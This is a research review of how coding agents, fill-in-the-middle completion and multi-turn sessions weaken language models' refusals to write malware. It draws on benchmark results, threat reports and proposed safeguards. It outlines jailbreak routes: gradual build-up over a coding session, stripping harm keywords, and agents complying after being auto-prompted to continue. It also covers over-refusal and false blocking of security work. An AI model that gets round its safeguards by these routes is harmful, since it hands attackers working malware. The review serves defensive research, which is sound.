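Saha and colleagues also gave the 80 explicit requests to the same seven models in plain chat. They report that placing a model in an agent multiplied its attack success rate by 1.6 on average. This figure covers only explicit requests in an empty workspace, so it excludes any effect of malicious files.

It is also an average of seven ratios, so a small absolute rise counts heavily if the model rarely complied in chat. The average success rate rises from 31.4% in chat to 44.8% in the agent, a factor of about 1.4.

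| Model | Chat | Agent | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.0% | 72.5% | +37.5 |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% | +25.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% | +15.0 |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% | +8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.8% | 60.0% | +6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% | −19.1 |

With about 80 requests per model, the margins of error are roughly 11 to 15 points. The rises for o1 and Llama-3.1-70B could be due to chance, but the other four are unlikely to be. GPT-4.1's fall is also larger than its margin. The agent agreed to help in about 35% of cases, almost the same as in chat, but the rate fell because it often asked for clarification that nobody was there to give and wrote no code.

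In the agents' logs, the researchers found cases in which a model refused at first, then complied after OpenHands automatically prompted it to continue without human help. In one example, GPT-4.1 recast the task as an educational simulation and began to write the program.

In chat, each model gave one reply, and a refusal ended the test. In the agent, a refusal could be followed by more turns, each of which gave the model another chance to comply. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing at each turn and the test ends as soon as it complies. If the turns are independent, its chance of refusing five times in a row is:

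0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%

Real turns are not independent, because the model's earlier refusal stays in its context and may make it more or less likely to refuse again. But even a modest chance of reversal could produce a rise as large as the one Saha and colleagues found, without any effect from files or tools. Sending the same follow-up messages in an ordinary chat would test this.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often nine models refused to write malware with and without an agent. Each model received 160 Python function headers with comments describing the malware that the function should contain. All nine refused less often in the agent, and the average refusal rate fell from 42.9% to 30.3%. GPT-3.5 accounted for half of the total drop, refusing 87.5% of the prompts on its own and 30.6% in the agent. Claude Opus hardly changed, refusing 98.9% on its own and 96.9% in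 the agent.

This agent could compile its code and revise it up to five times. It also saw the judge's score, which was zero for a refusal. The drop may therefore reflect feedback that discouraged refusals, as well as the move from a single answer to an agent.

### Risky operations in code and in words

On the same benchmark, Guo and colleagues also found that agents were less likely to reject a risky operation when it was described in natural language than when it was given as code. Young and Moody report this correctly, but Kumar and Maple reverse it, writing that agents accepted unsafe operations more readily in code.

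The experiment tested running code, not writing malware. The researchers wrote Python programs that performed risky operations, such as deleting a system file, and had GPT-4 turn each one into a short summary and a step-by-step description. An agent received one of these versions and had to carry out the operation in an isolated test environment. Scripts then checked the result, such as whether the file was gone. The table gives the results for an agent based on GPT-3.5, with 750 cases in each format.

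| Format | Rejected | Operation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Code with a persuasive introduction | 33.6% | 64.5% |
| Short summary in words | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| Step-by-step description in words | 5.3% | 88.4% |

An agent based on GPT-4 also rejected requests written as code more often than requests described in words. Guo and colleagues suggest that a description seems less risky because the agent has to turn it into code before running it. Agents may also be more cautious about running code supplied by someone else than code they have written themselves. In one example, GPT-3.5 refused to run a download command and warned about scripts from unknown sources, but then carried out the same download when the request described it in words.

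The opposite reports may stem from the malware-writing part of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues say that function headers in this part rarely triggered refusals, even in models that normally reject plain-language requests for malware. But they did not test the same 160 tasks in plain language, so they could not compare the two directly. "Rarely" is also too strong, since four of the nine models refused at least 40% of the prompts outside an agent.

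Differences in wording could explain why the result for risky operations seems to conflict with RMCBench, where models refused to complete malicious code less often than they refused explicit requests. RMCBench's explicit requests named the malware, while the descriptions in Guo's experiment mostly listed technical steps. Many of the risky operations were also examples of ordinary buggy code, which an agent has less reason to reject.

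How openly a request reveals harm may therefore matter more than whether it is in code or in words. In some of their tasks, Guo and colleagues sent an agent to websites with words such as "dangerous" in the address. When they replaced those words with random characters and left the websites unchanged, one agent's rejection rate fell from 23% to 0.8%. Removing keywords had a similar effect in JAWS-Bench, raising average compliance with written requests from 41.5% to 70.9%.

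### A single edit and a whole session

In a 2026 test, Kumar and Maple kept the harmful requests openly worded but changed how they reached the model. Between April and June, they ran Copilot's agent in VS Code with two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). Their 204 prompts came from three public collections; 78 were programming tasks, and the rest asked for many kinds of harmful information or text. The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot's safety by hiding harm in a workflow* mentions one about fooling a breathalyser and another about smuggling cash.

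Each model received every prompt in four conditions, which gave 816 results per condition.

| Condition | Harmful results |
|---|---|
| Direct chat | 8 of 816 |
| Request read from a file | 8 of 816 |
| Single code edit | 8 of 816 |
| Full development session | 816 of 816 |

A result counted as harmful only if it was specific and usable and did what the prompt asked. Warnings, partial answers and general discussion did not count. Two experts checked all 816 results from the full session, without knowing which model had written each one, and agreed on every label.

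The results from the three simple conditions are evidence against the idea that models refuse only in chat. Reading the request from a file did not weaken refusals, nor did asking for the answer as part of a code edit. The margin of error on the difference between any two of these conditions is about one percentage point, so even a small effect should have been visible. Each condition produced eight harmful results, all from the programming tasks, where the rate was 2.6%. Each model's count was also the same in all three conditions.

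In all these conditions, however, the agent was given the harmful request in plain words, whether in a message, a file or an instruction to edit code. None of them tested the completion of malicious code, and an unfinished program may contain no such request. Kumar and Maple's result therefore doesn't contradict the high compliance in JAWS-Bench, where the agent received malicious code to complete. The models were also different, and nobody appears to have published JAWS-Bench results for Kumar and Maple's four.

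In the full session, the same models wrote harmful answers to all 204 prompts into a file. The researchers supplied the harmful questions but not the answers. In this setting, at least, a refusal in chat did not predict what the agent would write during a longer task.

The 816 results are not independent, because Kumar and Maple ran many prompts in each session and started a fresh one only for each combination of model and condition. By the time an agent reached the later prompts, its context already contained its own harmful answers. It may have matched them, as Codex matched the buggy code it was given. It is safer to conclude that all four models failed under one script than to treat 100% as a precise estimate for other sessions. The script was also fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show how often such failures would occur with different wording or in a different order.

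### Code or gradual build-up

Kumar and Maple conclude that the development workflow caused the failure, not the prompts or the presence of code by itself. Their comparison supports ruling out those two explanations. It is less certain that the workflow was the cause, because the full session differed from the single code edit in several ways at once. It had more turns, gave the harmful material an apparent purpose, and let the agent build on its own earlier work.

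All of these could also be present in a conversation without code. The study did not test one, so we can't tell whether the coding environment contributed to the failure or whether gradual build-up was enough. If an equally long conversation about an ordinary writing project had also produced 816 harmful results out of 816, the problem would be long sessions in general. If the models had kept refusing there, that would be good evidence that coding work weakens refusals in a way that conversation does not.

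Other research makes gradual build-up a plausible cause. Kumar and Maple cite Crescendo, an earlier method that steers a model towards harmful output over several turns. Young and Moody describe MOCHA, a 2025 benchmark that splits malicious coding tasks into innocent-looking requests across a dialogue. In its tests, multi-turn attacks opened gaps in rejection rates of up to 54.1 points, the largest for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. These results suggest that this kind of failure doesn't require an agent with access to files.

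The agents in JAWS-Bench and *RedCode* also had extra turns, so the same doubt applies to the comparisons of models with and without an agent. It applies less to the differences between workspaces, because Saha and colleagues used the same agent software in all three. The rise in GPT-4.1's compliance from 51% for keyword-free requests to more than 96% for unfinished programs is therefore better evidence that malicious code in the workspace affects compliance.

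Copilot's safeguards did not prevent the failure in the full session. Kumar and Maple left the safety settings at their defaults, and no session ended in a refusal or a safe alternative. GitHub says a content filter in Copilot Chat scans prompts and responses and blocks harmful content before the user sees it, but does not make clear whether the filter treats text written into a file as a response. If it doesn't, the filter would miss harmful text in files, and a safeguard would have to inspect files and whole sessions as well.

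Kumar and Maple say they disclosed their findings to the affected companies. The Next Web reported that the researchers had contacted Anthropic, Google and GitHub for comment, but its article included no replies. GitHub might reject most of these prompts as off-topic if they were reported to its bug bounty program, although the agent produced the harmful answers during what looked like ordinary programming work.

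## How much do these results say about real attacks?

The results provide little direct evidence about real attacks. Most of the tests described so far measure whether a model goes along with a harmful task. Few check whether the resulting code works, and none measures whether it gave the user something they couldn't have got otherwise. Threat reports show that attackers do use AI to write malware, but the cases they describe involve chatbots, coding agents and programs that call models directly.

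### Four meanings of failure

A model can fail a safety test in at least four ways. It can fail to refuse, continue a malicious file, produce harmful code that runs, or give an attacker something they lacked, such as a program they couldn't have written. A study may report any of the first three as an attack success rate.

Models can comply with malicious requests far more often than they produce harmful code that runs. RMCBench counts any completion of a malicious file as harmful, whether or not the program works. In JAWS-Bench, agents complied with 77.7% of the single-file tasks, but only 4.3% of those tasks led to harmful code that ran.

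The table shows what six benchmarks score. Two of them, MOCHA and MalwareBench, test only written requests. MOCHA spreads some of its requests over several turns, and MalwareBench combines 320 requests for malware with 11 jailbreak methods. Hammurabi's Code is described below.

| Benchmark | Refusal | Continuing a malicious file | Whether the code works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammurabi's Code | Yes | No | No |
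| MOCHA | Yes | No | No |
| MalwareBench | Yes | No | A judge grades the code without running it |
| RMCBench | Yes | Yes | No |
| RedCode | Yes | Function headers only | Scripts check risky operations; a malware scanner checks generated programs |
| JAWS-Bench | Yes | Yes | An agent tries to run it |

None of the six measured what an attacker gains. CyberSecEval 3, a benchmark from Meta, comes closer because part of it tests whether a model makes human attackers more effective. Young and Moody leave that part out of their review of malicious-code benchmarks because it doesn't test refusals.

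A model that refuses more often can still be more dangerous, because more of the malware it does write may work. In RedCode, more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more sophisticated and effective malware. Suppose a weaker model refuses 20% of requests and 10% of the programs it writes work, while a stronger model refuses 50% of requests and 60% of its programs work. The weaker model produces working malware for 8% of requests (0.8 × 0.1) and the stronger one for 30% (0.5 × 0.6).

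### What Hammurabi's Code counts as harmful

Hammurabi's Code measures only whether models are willing to answer its prompts. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote the 509 prompts and sent them to 70 chat models with 3 to 504 billion parameters. Each response was labelled as a refusal, a refusal with harmless information, an answer with a warning, or an answer without one. Both kinds of answer count as harmful.

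A broken or incomplete program therefore scores the same as a working one. The researchers chose this scoring to measure alignment rather than ability.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues don't count an answer as safe just because it includes a warning. They argue that the user may ignore the warning. This rule is sensible for code, since a program runs just as well with a warning above it. But it greatly affects the results, because refusals and warnings were the most common responses to the malware prompts.

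The overall score also doesn't measure how often the models write malware, because only 155 of the prompts concern malware. The others cover copyright and a mixed group of dangerous or unfair uses, including phishing and biased code. Among the malware prompts, the models answered close to half of the requests for remote access tools but only 10% to 20% of those in most other subcategories. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that remote access tools have so many legitimate uses that the stated criminal purpose may not have been enough to make the models refuse.

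Three of the 70 models specialised in code. They came 20th, 49th and 62nd when all 70 were ranked from fewest to most harmful answers given without a warning, so specialising in code did not reliably make a model safer. Every test was an ordinary text exchange, so the ranking doesn't show how any of the models would behave in an editor. Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to code completion.

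### Refusal rates from different prompt sets

Young and Moody's May 2026 review covers thirteen sets of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. The sets contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts. They differ in what they ask for, how they disguise it and who or what labels the responses, and Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different sets can't be compared.

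GPT-4.1's results differ widely between benchmarks. In JAWS-Bench, it complied with 15% of explicit requests for malware. But in CIRCLE, which tests whether models will run code that exhausts a computer's memory, processor or disk, it refused only 0.5% of risky requests.

The mix of prompts can also change a model's overall refusal rate. In an unpublished test of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that the models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but fewer matching requests for programs, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If a model refuses 95% of requests for information and 55% of requests for programs, its overall refusal rate is 75% on an even mix and 87% on a set with four times as many requests for information as for programs.

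The labels are another source of uncertainty. None of the thirteen sets reports a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. This measures how far several people or models agree on labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all responses get the same label, as in some completion tests. If two judges each call 90% of responses harmful, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

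Missing statistics don't show that the labels are wrong. They matter less when a script checks something objective, such as whether a file has disappeared, than when a language model judges whether a response is harmful. MalwareBench compared its judges with expert labels on 300 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 67%.

Hammurabi's Code, which is not among the thirteen sets, shows that researchers can measure agreement with reasonable effort. Three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, and their agreement was 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used those labels to train an automatic classifier for the remaining responses. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters.

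For completion, comparisons within one study are therefore the most useful. RMCBench found that chat models refused 15% of completion prompts, and Cheng and colleagues reported a 99.4% success rate against Copilot, but the two studies used different prompts, judges and definitions of harm. Comparing these figures can't show that an inline tool is more dangerous than a chat model.

### Does completion give attackers anything new?

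Code completion arguably adds little to a real attack, because a user who asks a model to finish a malicious program already has most of it. The gaps in RMCBench averaged 3.8 lines, which a competent programmer could often fill without help.

Attackers can also download models that rarely refuse. Hammurabi's Code included several, such as the Dolphin models, whose developers removed refusals from the training data. These models still gave some warnings and harmless alternatives, but they generally produced more harmful answers than the models they were built from. The licence for Llama 3 forbids using it to create malware, but that may not deter someone who is already breaking the law. The malicious projects in JAWS-Bench came from an uncensored version of Mistral, so anyone with the same model could produce whole malicious programs without a commercial completion tool.

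However, the number of missing lines is a poor measure of how hard they are to write. A user might have a program's menus, settings and file handling but be unable to write the one function that makes it work. A short completion could supply that function.

A user can also request completions repeatedly. Suppose a user starts with 20 lines and accepts 45 suggestions of four lines each. The model has then written 180 of the program's 200 lines, or 90%, but its last suggestion added only 2%. Someone who tested only that last step would conclude that the user already had almost the whole program.

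Downloadable models may not be a full substitute, either. In February 2026, Google described Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model that relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes attackers who pooled accounts and automated sign-ups to keep their access to paid models. They would have had less reason to do this if free models had met all their needs.

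That advantage may not last. Anthropic (2026) reports that the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, with only one case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. A downloadable model may therefore be useful to attackers without matching the strongest commercial ones.

AI companies have described AI's overall benefit to attackers in different ways. OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining "novel offensive capability" from its models. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's 2026 report says that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Neither statement is specifically about code completion, and both could be true, because a method that is familiar to security experts can still be new to the person who gets it from a model.

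The argument that completion adds little is strongest for a skilled programmer who needs a few routine lines, and much weaker for someone who can't write the central function or who builds most of a program from suggestions.

### Legitimate uses of the same code

Some people who complete malicious code are trying to stop attacks. Security staff write programs that imitate malware to test their defences, researchers reconstruct damaged samples to learn how they work, and teachers use simplified examples in class. An unfinished file may look the same whether a defender or an attacker wrote it.

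Al-Kaswan and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried using other language models to label the responses they had collected. Google's Gemma 2 models refused to classify illicit material, even though the task was only to judge whether each response was harmful.

A refusal rate doesn't penalize a model for refusing harmless requests. A model that declined to complete any code involving encryption or remote access could do very well on a malware benchmark and be useless to many developers. CyberSecEval 2 therefore includes a false refusal rate, the share of harmless security requests that a model declines because they resemble harmful ones. A completion test could measure false refusals by including unfinished defensive tools and teaching examples.

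### How attackers have used coding tools

Attackers who get caught commonly use AI to write malicious tools. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the company's findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

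Several of the published cases involve chat. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes how a Russian-speaking group used ChatGPT accounts to refine Windows malware and debug code. In a later case, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that used ChatGPT to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords. IT Brew (2025) reports that the models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate use. The group may still have got help with more ordinary-looking parts. That would fit the finding that models refuse less often when a request does not state its purpose.

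Attackers also disguise their purpose. In November 2025, Google reported that some had posed as students, and in May 2026 it described others who invented a scenario and told the model to act as a security expert. Attackers might not need such a story with a completion tool, because they can give it an unfinished file without explaining what the code is for.

Other attackers have switched to agents. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes criminals who used coding agents to expand a data extortion scheme. CyberInsider summarises a 2026 Google report about an attacker who combined a coding chatbot with prewritten agent instructions to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials. Google's researchers considered the operation's speed and independence more significant than its methods, which were not new. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026)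 describes a shift from basic prompting to systems of several agents.

Some malware contacts a model while the malware is running, with no code editor involved. One example in Google's May report is PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap.

Google's May report covers chat prompts, agents, plugins and automated calls to models, but does not mention inline completion. This is some evidence that the attackers Google was tracking did not rely heavily on completion, but the evidence is weak for several reasons.

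Threat reports contain selected cases, and some reports have little to do with code. The eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams, the targeting of individuals and influence operations. AI companies also see only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly appear to use several models, and no provider has a record of what attackers do with models they run on their own computers.

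Misuse of code completion may also be harder to notice than misuse of chat. Attackers often describe what they want in chat, and an investigator can read those messages later. An editor sends fragments of code, which the provider may keep only briefly or not at all. GitHub and Microsoft, which run Copilot's inline suggestions, would be better placed to look for this misuse than a company that mainly sees chat.

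Finished malware usually doesn't show how its author made it. Google's May report describes an attack program that exploited a previously unknown flaw, and Google was highly confident that its author had used AI. The evidence included textbook-style explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Such clues can suggest that a language model was used, but they can't show whether the code came from a chat window, an agent or an editor.

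The known cases suggest why attackers might not bother with completion. Many already get useful help from chat and agents by hiding their purpose or splitting up the work. If those methods became harder, completion might become more attractive, and past threat reports would be a poor guide to attackers' behavior.

### An experiment that would isolate the interface

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives one model the same malicious code in a chat message and in a fill-in-the-middle (FIM) prompt. Of the experiments still to be done, this would be the most useful.

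Researchers could use an open instruct model that accepts both chat and fill-in-the-middle prompts, such as Qwen3-Coder, and run it on their own computers to avoid product filters. They would take complete malicious projects and remove from each one function that the program needs to do harm. The model would see the same surrounding code in both formats. A comment describing the missing function would appear in both or in neither, because an extra explanation in chat could itself cause refusals.

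Another comparison would be to remove harmless functions from the same projects and ask the model to fill them in. If the model refused to write those too, it would probably be reacting to the whole file and not just the missing piece.

The researchers would then run each finished program in an isolated environment, using tests that the original program passes and the incomplete one fails. This is stricter than checking for errors, since a program can run without errors and do nothing. They would count refusals separately from broken code, so that a model that writes broken code doesn't look safe.

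Each function appears in both formats, so the researchers can compare results in pairs. Let b be the number of functions for which only the FIM prompt led to working code, c the number for which only the chat message did, and n the total. The difference between the two success rates, with its approximate 95% margin of error, is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

Suppose a study tests the same 200 functions in both formats. Both formats lead to working code for 60 functions, only FIM for 52, only chat for 10 and neither for 78. The success rates are 56% for FIM and 35% for chat, a difference of 21 points with a margin of error of 7.1 points. If the study had used a different set of 200 functions for each format, the margin would have been 9.5 points.

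Even a clear difference might reflect ability rather than safety. The researchers would therefore repeat the test on ordinary projects with missing functions of similar difficulty. In this invented example, the model is simply better at filling gaps with FIM:

| Working code | FIM prompt | Chat message |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious projects | 56% | 35% |
| Ordinary projects | 80% | 50% |
| Malicious rate divided by ordinary rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |

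In both formats, the model produces working malicious code 70% as often as working ordinary code. The interface would then have had no effect on the model's tendency to avoid writing malicious code, despite the 21-point gap. If the figures had been 95% for FIM and 30% for chat, that tendency would be much weaker in FIM.

This experiment would show whether the interface changes what a model writes, but not how much an attacker gains. Measuring that gain would require human participants with different levels of skill, some with a completion tool and some without. They could write harmless programs that are about as hard to write as malware, while researchers recorded who finished and how long it took.

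## What safeguards can cover completion?

Companies can add safeguards for completion during training, by teaching a model to refuse or by keeping malware out of the training data. After training, they can screen requests and suggestions, limit the kinds of request they accept, and inspect the code written to files. For hosted products, screening is the most practical choice, because a classifier can read an unfinished file without a chat template. But safeguards added after training run on the company's servers, so they don't protect a model that people download.

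The table shows which settings each safeguard can reach. "Hosted" means that it works only when a company runs the model for its users.

| Safeguard | Completion task in chat | Inline product | Base model with FIM | Instruct model without template | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training with code and partial answers | Yes | If the vendor trains its completion model this way | No | Probably in part | Yes |
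| Classifiers on input and output | Hosted | Hosted | Hosted | Hosted | Hosted |
| Removing malware from training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on raw completion and prefilled answers | Prefilled answers only | No | Hosted | Hosted | Prefilled answers only |
| Inspecting files and sessions | Sessions only | Possible | No | No | Yes |

### Refusal training that includes code

Qi and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They assembled 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal followed the request directly. The other half of the time, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to repeat its usual answers to harmless requests. The training minimised this quantity:

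0.2 × average[ −log p(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of the harmful answer) ] + 0.8 × average[ −log p(usual answer | harmless request) ]

Each −log p is small when the model gives the desired text a high probability, so the first part rewards the model for refusing after a harmful opening, and the second rewards it for keeping its other behaviour unchanged.

This training made the model far less likely to continue a harmful answer and only slightly less helpful. In a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

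Training examples that pair a request and a partial answer with a refusal could be adapted for completion. The code around the cursor would replace the request and partial answer, and a signal that the editor recognises would replace the refusal. The harmless examples would need as much care as the harmful ones. They should include backup tools, security tests and other code that resembles malware, because if every example involving encryption ended in a refusal, the model would learn to avoid encryption. No published study appears to have trained a model this way on fill-in-the-middle prompts.

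Training models against other attacks can also make them less likely to continue a partly written harmful answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method designed to resist jailbreak prompts. When replies already began with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, the method lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. But the benefit was very uneven. With the method, the rate was 5.5% or lower on three models, so it must have averaged at least 46% on the other two. Some models may therefore still need training on partly written answers.

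Training on malicious coding requests also helps, at least in chat. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on about 10,000 malicious coding prompts. The average refusal rate on RMCBench, which was not used in training, rose from 29.8% to 51.6%, a gain of 21.8 percentage points. The researchers report a gain of 28.1 points, apparently because they divided the nine models' total gain by seven. Their results don't separate RMCBench's completion prompts from its written requests, so the gain on completion prompts alone could be larger or smaller.

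Eight of the nine models lost no more than two points on coding tests, and one of those improved. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 3.9 points, which is a concern because inline products often use small models. The tests were short, ordinary exercises, so they wouldn't reveal whether a model had started to refuse to write harmless security tools.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, adding a safety instruction to the prompt. Depending on the model, refusals fell by as much as 4.5 points or rose by as much as 14.2. A standard FIM prompt has no place for such an instruction.

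### Classifiers that read the code

A classifier is a separate model, or a small addition to the main one, that estimates whether a text is harmful. It can read the code before and after the cursor as plain text, so it can protect even a base model that has never learned to refuse.

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues found that completion tools relied mainly on lists of sensitive words. GitHub now says that it filters inline suggestions for harmful or offensive content and insecure code, but it doesn't explain how the filters work. For its safety tests, it lists the risks of hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks and code vulnerabilities, with no separate category for malicious code. Vulnerability checks look for accidental flaws, so they may miss well-written malware that has none.

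GitHub's other protections are also poorly suited to stopping malicious completions. Copilot can block suggestions that match public code, which might stop a word-for-word copy of known malware, but only if the user or their employer has turned that setting on. The developer also has to accept each suggestion, which guards against accidents but doesn't stop a developer who wants the malware.

Anthropic's classifiers come closer to what completion needs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, they run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and check everything the model reads, including files. They are meant to catch requests for malware, exploits and attack tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says the newer Fable 5.2 has classifiers for the same categories. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists several cheaper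 models with classifiers, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

A malicious file can therefore trigger a block even when the user's message is harmless. The checks also seem to apply in other companies' editors. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply attributes a blocked request to Anthropic's filter, which it says checks the codebase as well as the chat.

These classifiers cover only requests to Anthropic's models. Inline suggestions often come from a vendor's own completion model, such as Cursor's Tab or JetBrains' Mellum, so the classifiers are more likely to cover coding agents than inline suggestions. There appear to be no published figures on how often the classifiers catch unfinished malware.

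Researchers have reached different conclusions about what a classifier should check. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of small open models, recommends checking the prompt, because a partly written answer can't interfere with that check. But Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a model's internal signals of harm were hard to separate just after the prompt and became clearer as a harmful answer got longer. Checking the prompt works well when the request is openly harmful, while checking the answer works well when the prompt disguises the harm. In completion, the user supplies both the context and the start of the answer, so a classifier should probably read the whole file together with the proposed code.

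Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used their inserted assistant marker to build two checks that run while a model writes. The first inserts the marker about every 100 tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the software stops the answer; otherwise, it discards the branch and the answer continues. The second check applies their probe for harm at the marker, and it caught nearly all harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens long.

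Both checks depend on what the model learned in chat training, so they might work for an instruct model that receives FIM prompts, but probably not for a base model. Nobody appears to have tried them on FIM prompts. Many inline suggestions are shorter than 100 tokens, so one check before display might be enough.

Classifiers can also block harmless work. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety classifier, wrongly flagged 6.7% of the ordinary programming exercises in HumanEval. It flagged only 1.3% of the prompts in XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, so a low false-positive rate in conversation doesn't guarantee a low one on code. Anthropic calls its safeguards "intentionally broad" and warns that even routine security work on Fable 5 and 5.1 will often trigger a switch to a different model.

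To reduce the blocking of legitimate work, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates work that is almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware, from work that defenders also do. The classifiers always block the first kind, but defenders can apply for permission to do the second. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded this scheme to three levels of access, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

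### How false positives add up over a day

A false-positive rate that seems small in chat can be a nuisance in an editor, because developers receive so many suggestions. Suppose a developer receives 500 harmless suggestions a day, and a filter makes independent mistakes on them. These numbers are invented:

| False-positive rate | Suggestions wrongly blocked per day | Chance of at least one wrong block in a day |
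|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰⁰, where f is the false-positive rate. At Llama Guard's rate of 6.7%, the developer would lose about 34 suggestions a day. The real rate could be higher or lower because inline suggestions differ from HumanEval exercises.

The low proportion of correct alarms is a bigger problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 such developers, who together receive 5 million suggestions a day, and 50 of those suggestions would continue malicious code. A filter that catches 90% of malicious suggestions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones would produce 45 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct, so the company couldn't reasonably suspend an account over a single alarm.

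A second, slower check could reduce false alarms. Cheng and colleagues suggest using a quick check to sort inputs by risk, then examining the output more closely when the risk is higher. In the same invented example, suppose a slower classifier reviews only the flagged suggestions. It clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps the flag on 90% of the malicious ones. About 40 correct alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. The slower check would run on only about 0.1% of suggestions, so it would hardly affect the average delay. However, the system would catch 81% of malicious suggestions, down from 90%.

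A filter's false positives would cluster in certain projects. Most developers might never have a suggestion wrongly blocked, while someone writing a security tool might have one blocked every few seconds, because each new suggestion is based on the same suspicious-looking file. A company should therefore measure false positives per project as well as across all suggestions.

### Removing malware from training data

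Developers can also try to keep malicious code out of a model's training data. This is the only safeguard in the table that covers every setting, including base models and small models that run offline.

The developers of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training language models, scanned it with the antivirus program ClamAV and removed the files it flagged. Antivirus programs rely heavily on patterns from known malware, so a scan like this can miss malicious source code that nobody has catalogued. Public malware is also easy to find, as RMCBench's collection from GitHub shows.

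A stricter training-data filter could exclude whole repositories whose descriptions mention malware. It would also remove defensive tools and teaching examples, and the resulting model might be worse at recognising malicious code. That would make it less useful to security staff who analyse attacks, and could weaken any safety check that relies on the model's activations.

Even removing all malicious code from the training data would leave its building blocks, such as file encryption, which backup software also needs. A model that has never seen ransomware could still fill a gap in a ransomware program by combining ordinary programming skills with the surrounding code. Removal therefore probably does more to prevent a model from inventing a whole attack than from finishing a short passage.

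Nobody appears to have measured how removing malware from the training data affects a model's completions of malicious and harmless files. Researchers could train two small models on the same code, leaving the malware out for one of them, and compare how often each produces working completions for both kinds of file.

### Limits on raw completion and prefilled answers

Some services let a developer supply the beginning of the model's reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill for skipping introductions and enforcing formats such as JSON. Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request includes a prefill. In its migration guide, Anthropic tells developers to use system prompt instructions instead, which give them less direct control over how a reply begins.

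Removing prefill prevents a user from starting a harmful answer for the model, but the user can still put unfinished code in an ordinary message. The model can then refuse from its first word, yet the chat models in RMCBench rarely refused to finish malicious programs given to them this way. Removing prefill therefore does not make up for a lack of code in refusal training.

DeepSeek and Mistral still accept bare prompts in their FIM services. They can't simply ban raw completion, because their customers pay for it. They could restrict it to less capable models, verify users, limit how quickly one account can send requests, or run classifiers on every prompt. A company could also use a format such as SRI, which lets an instruct model complete code inside a chat message.

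These limits mainly burden developers who build completion tools. Extra verification may be tolerable for a large software company but awkward for a hobbyist. Limits on a hosted service don't affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because they can write any prompt, including a prefilled answer.

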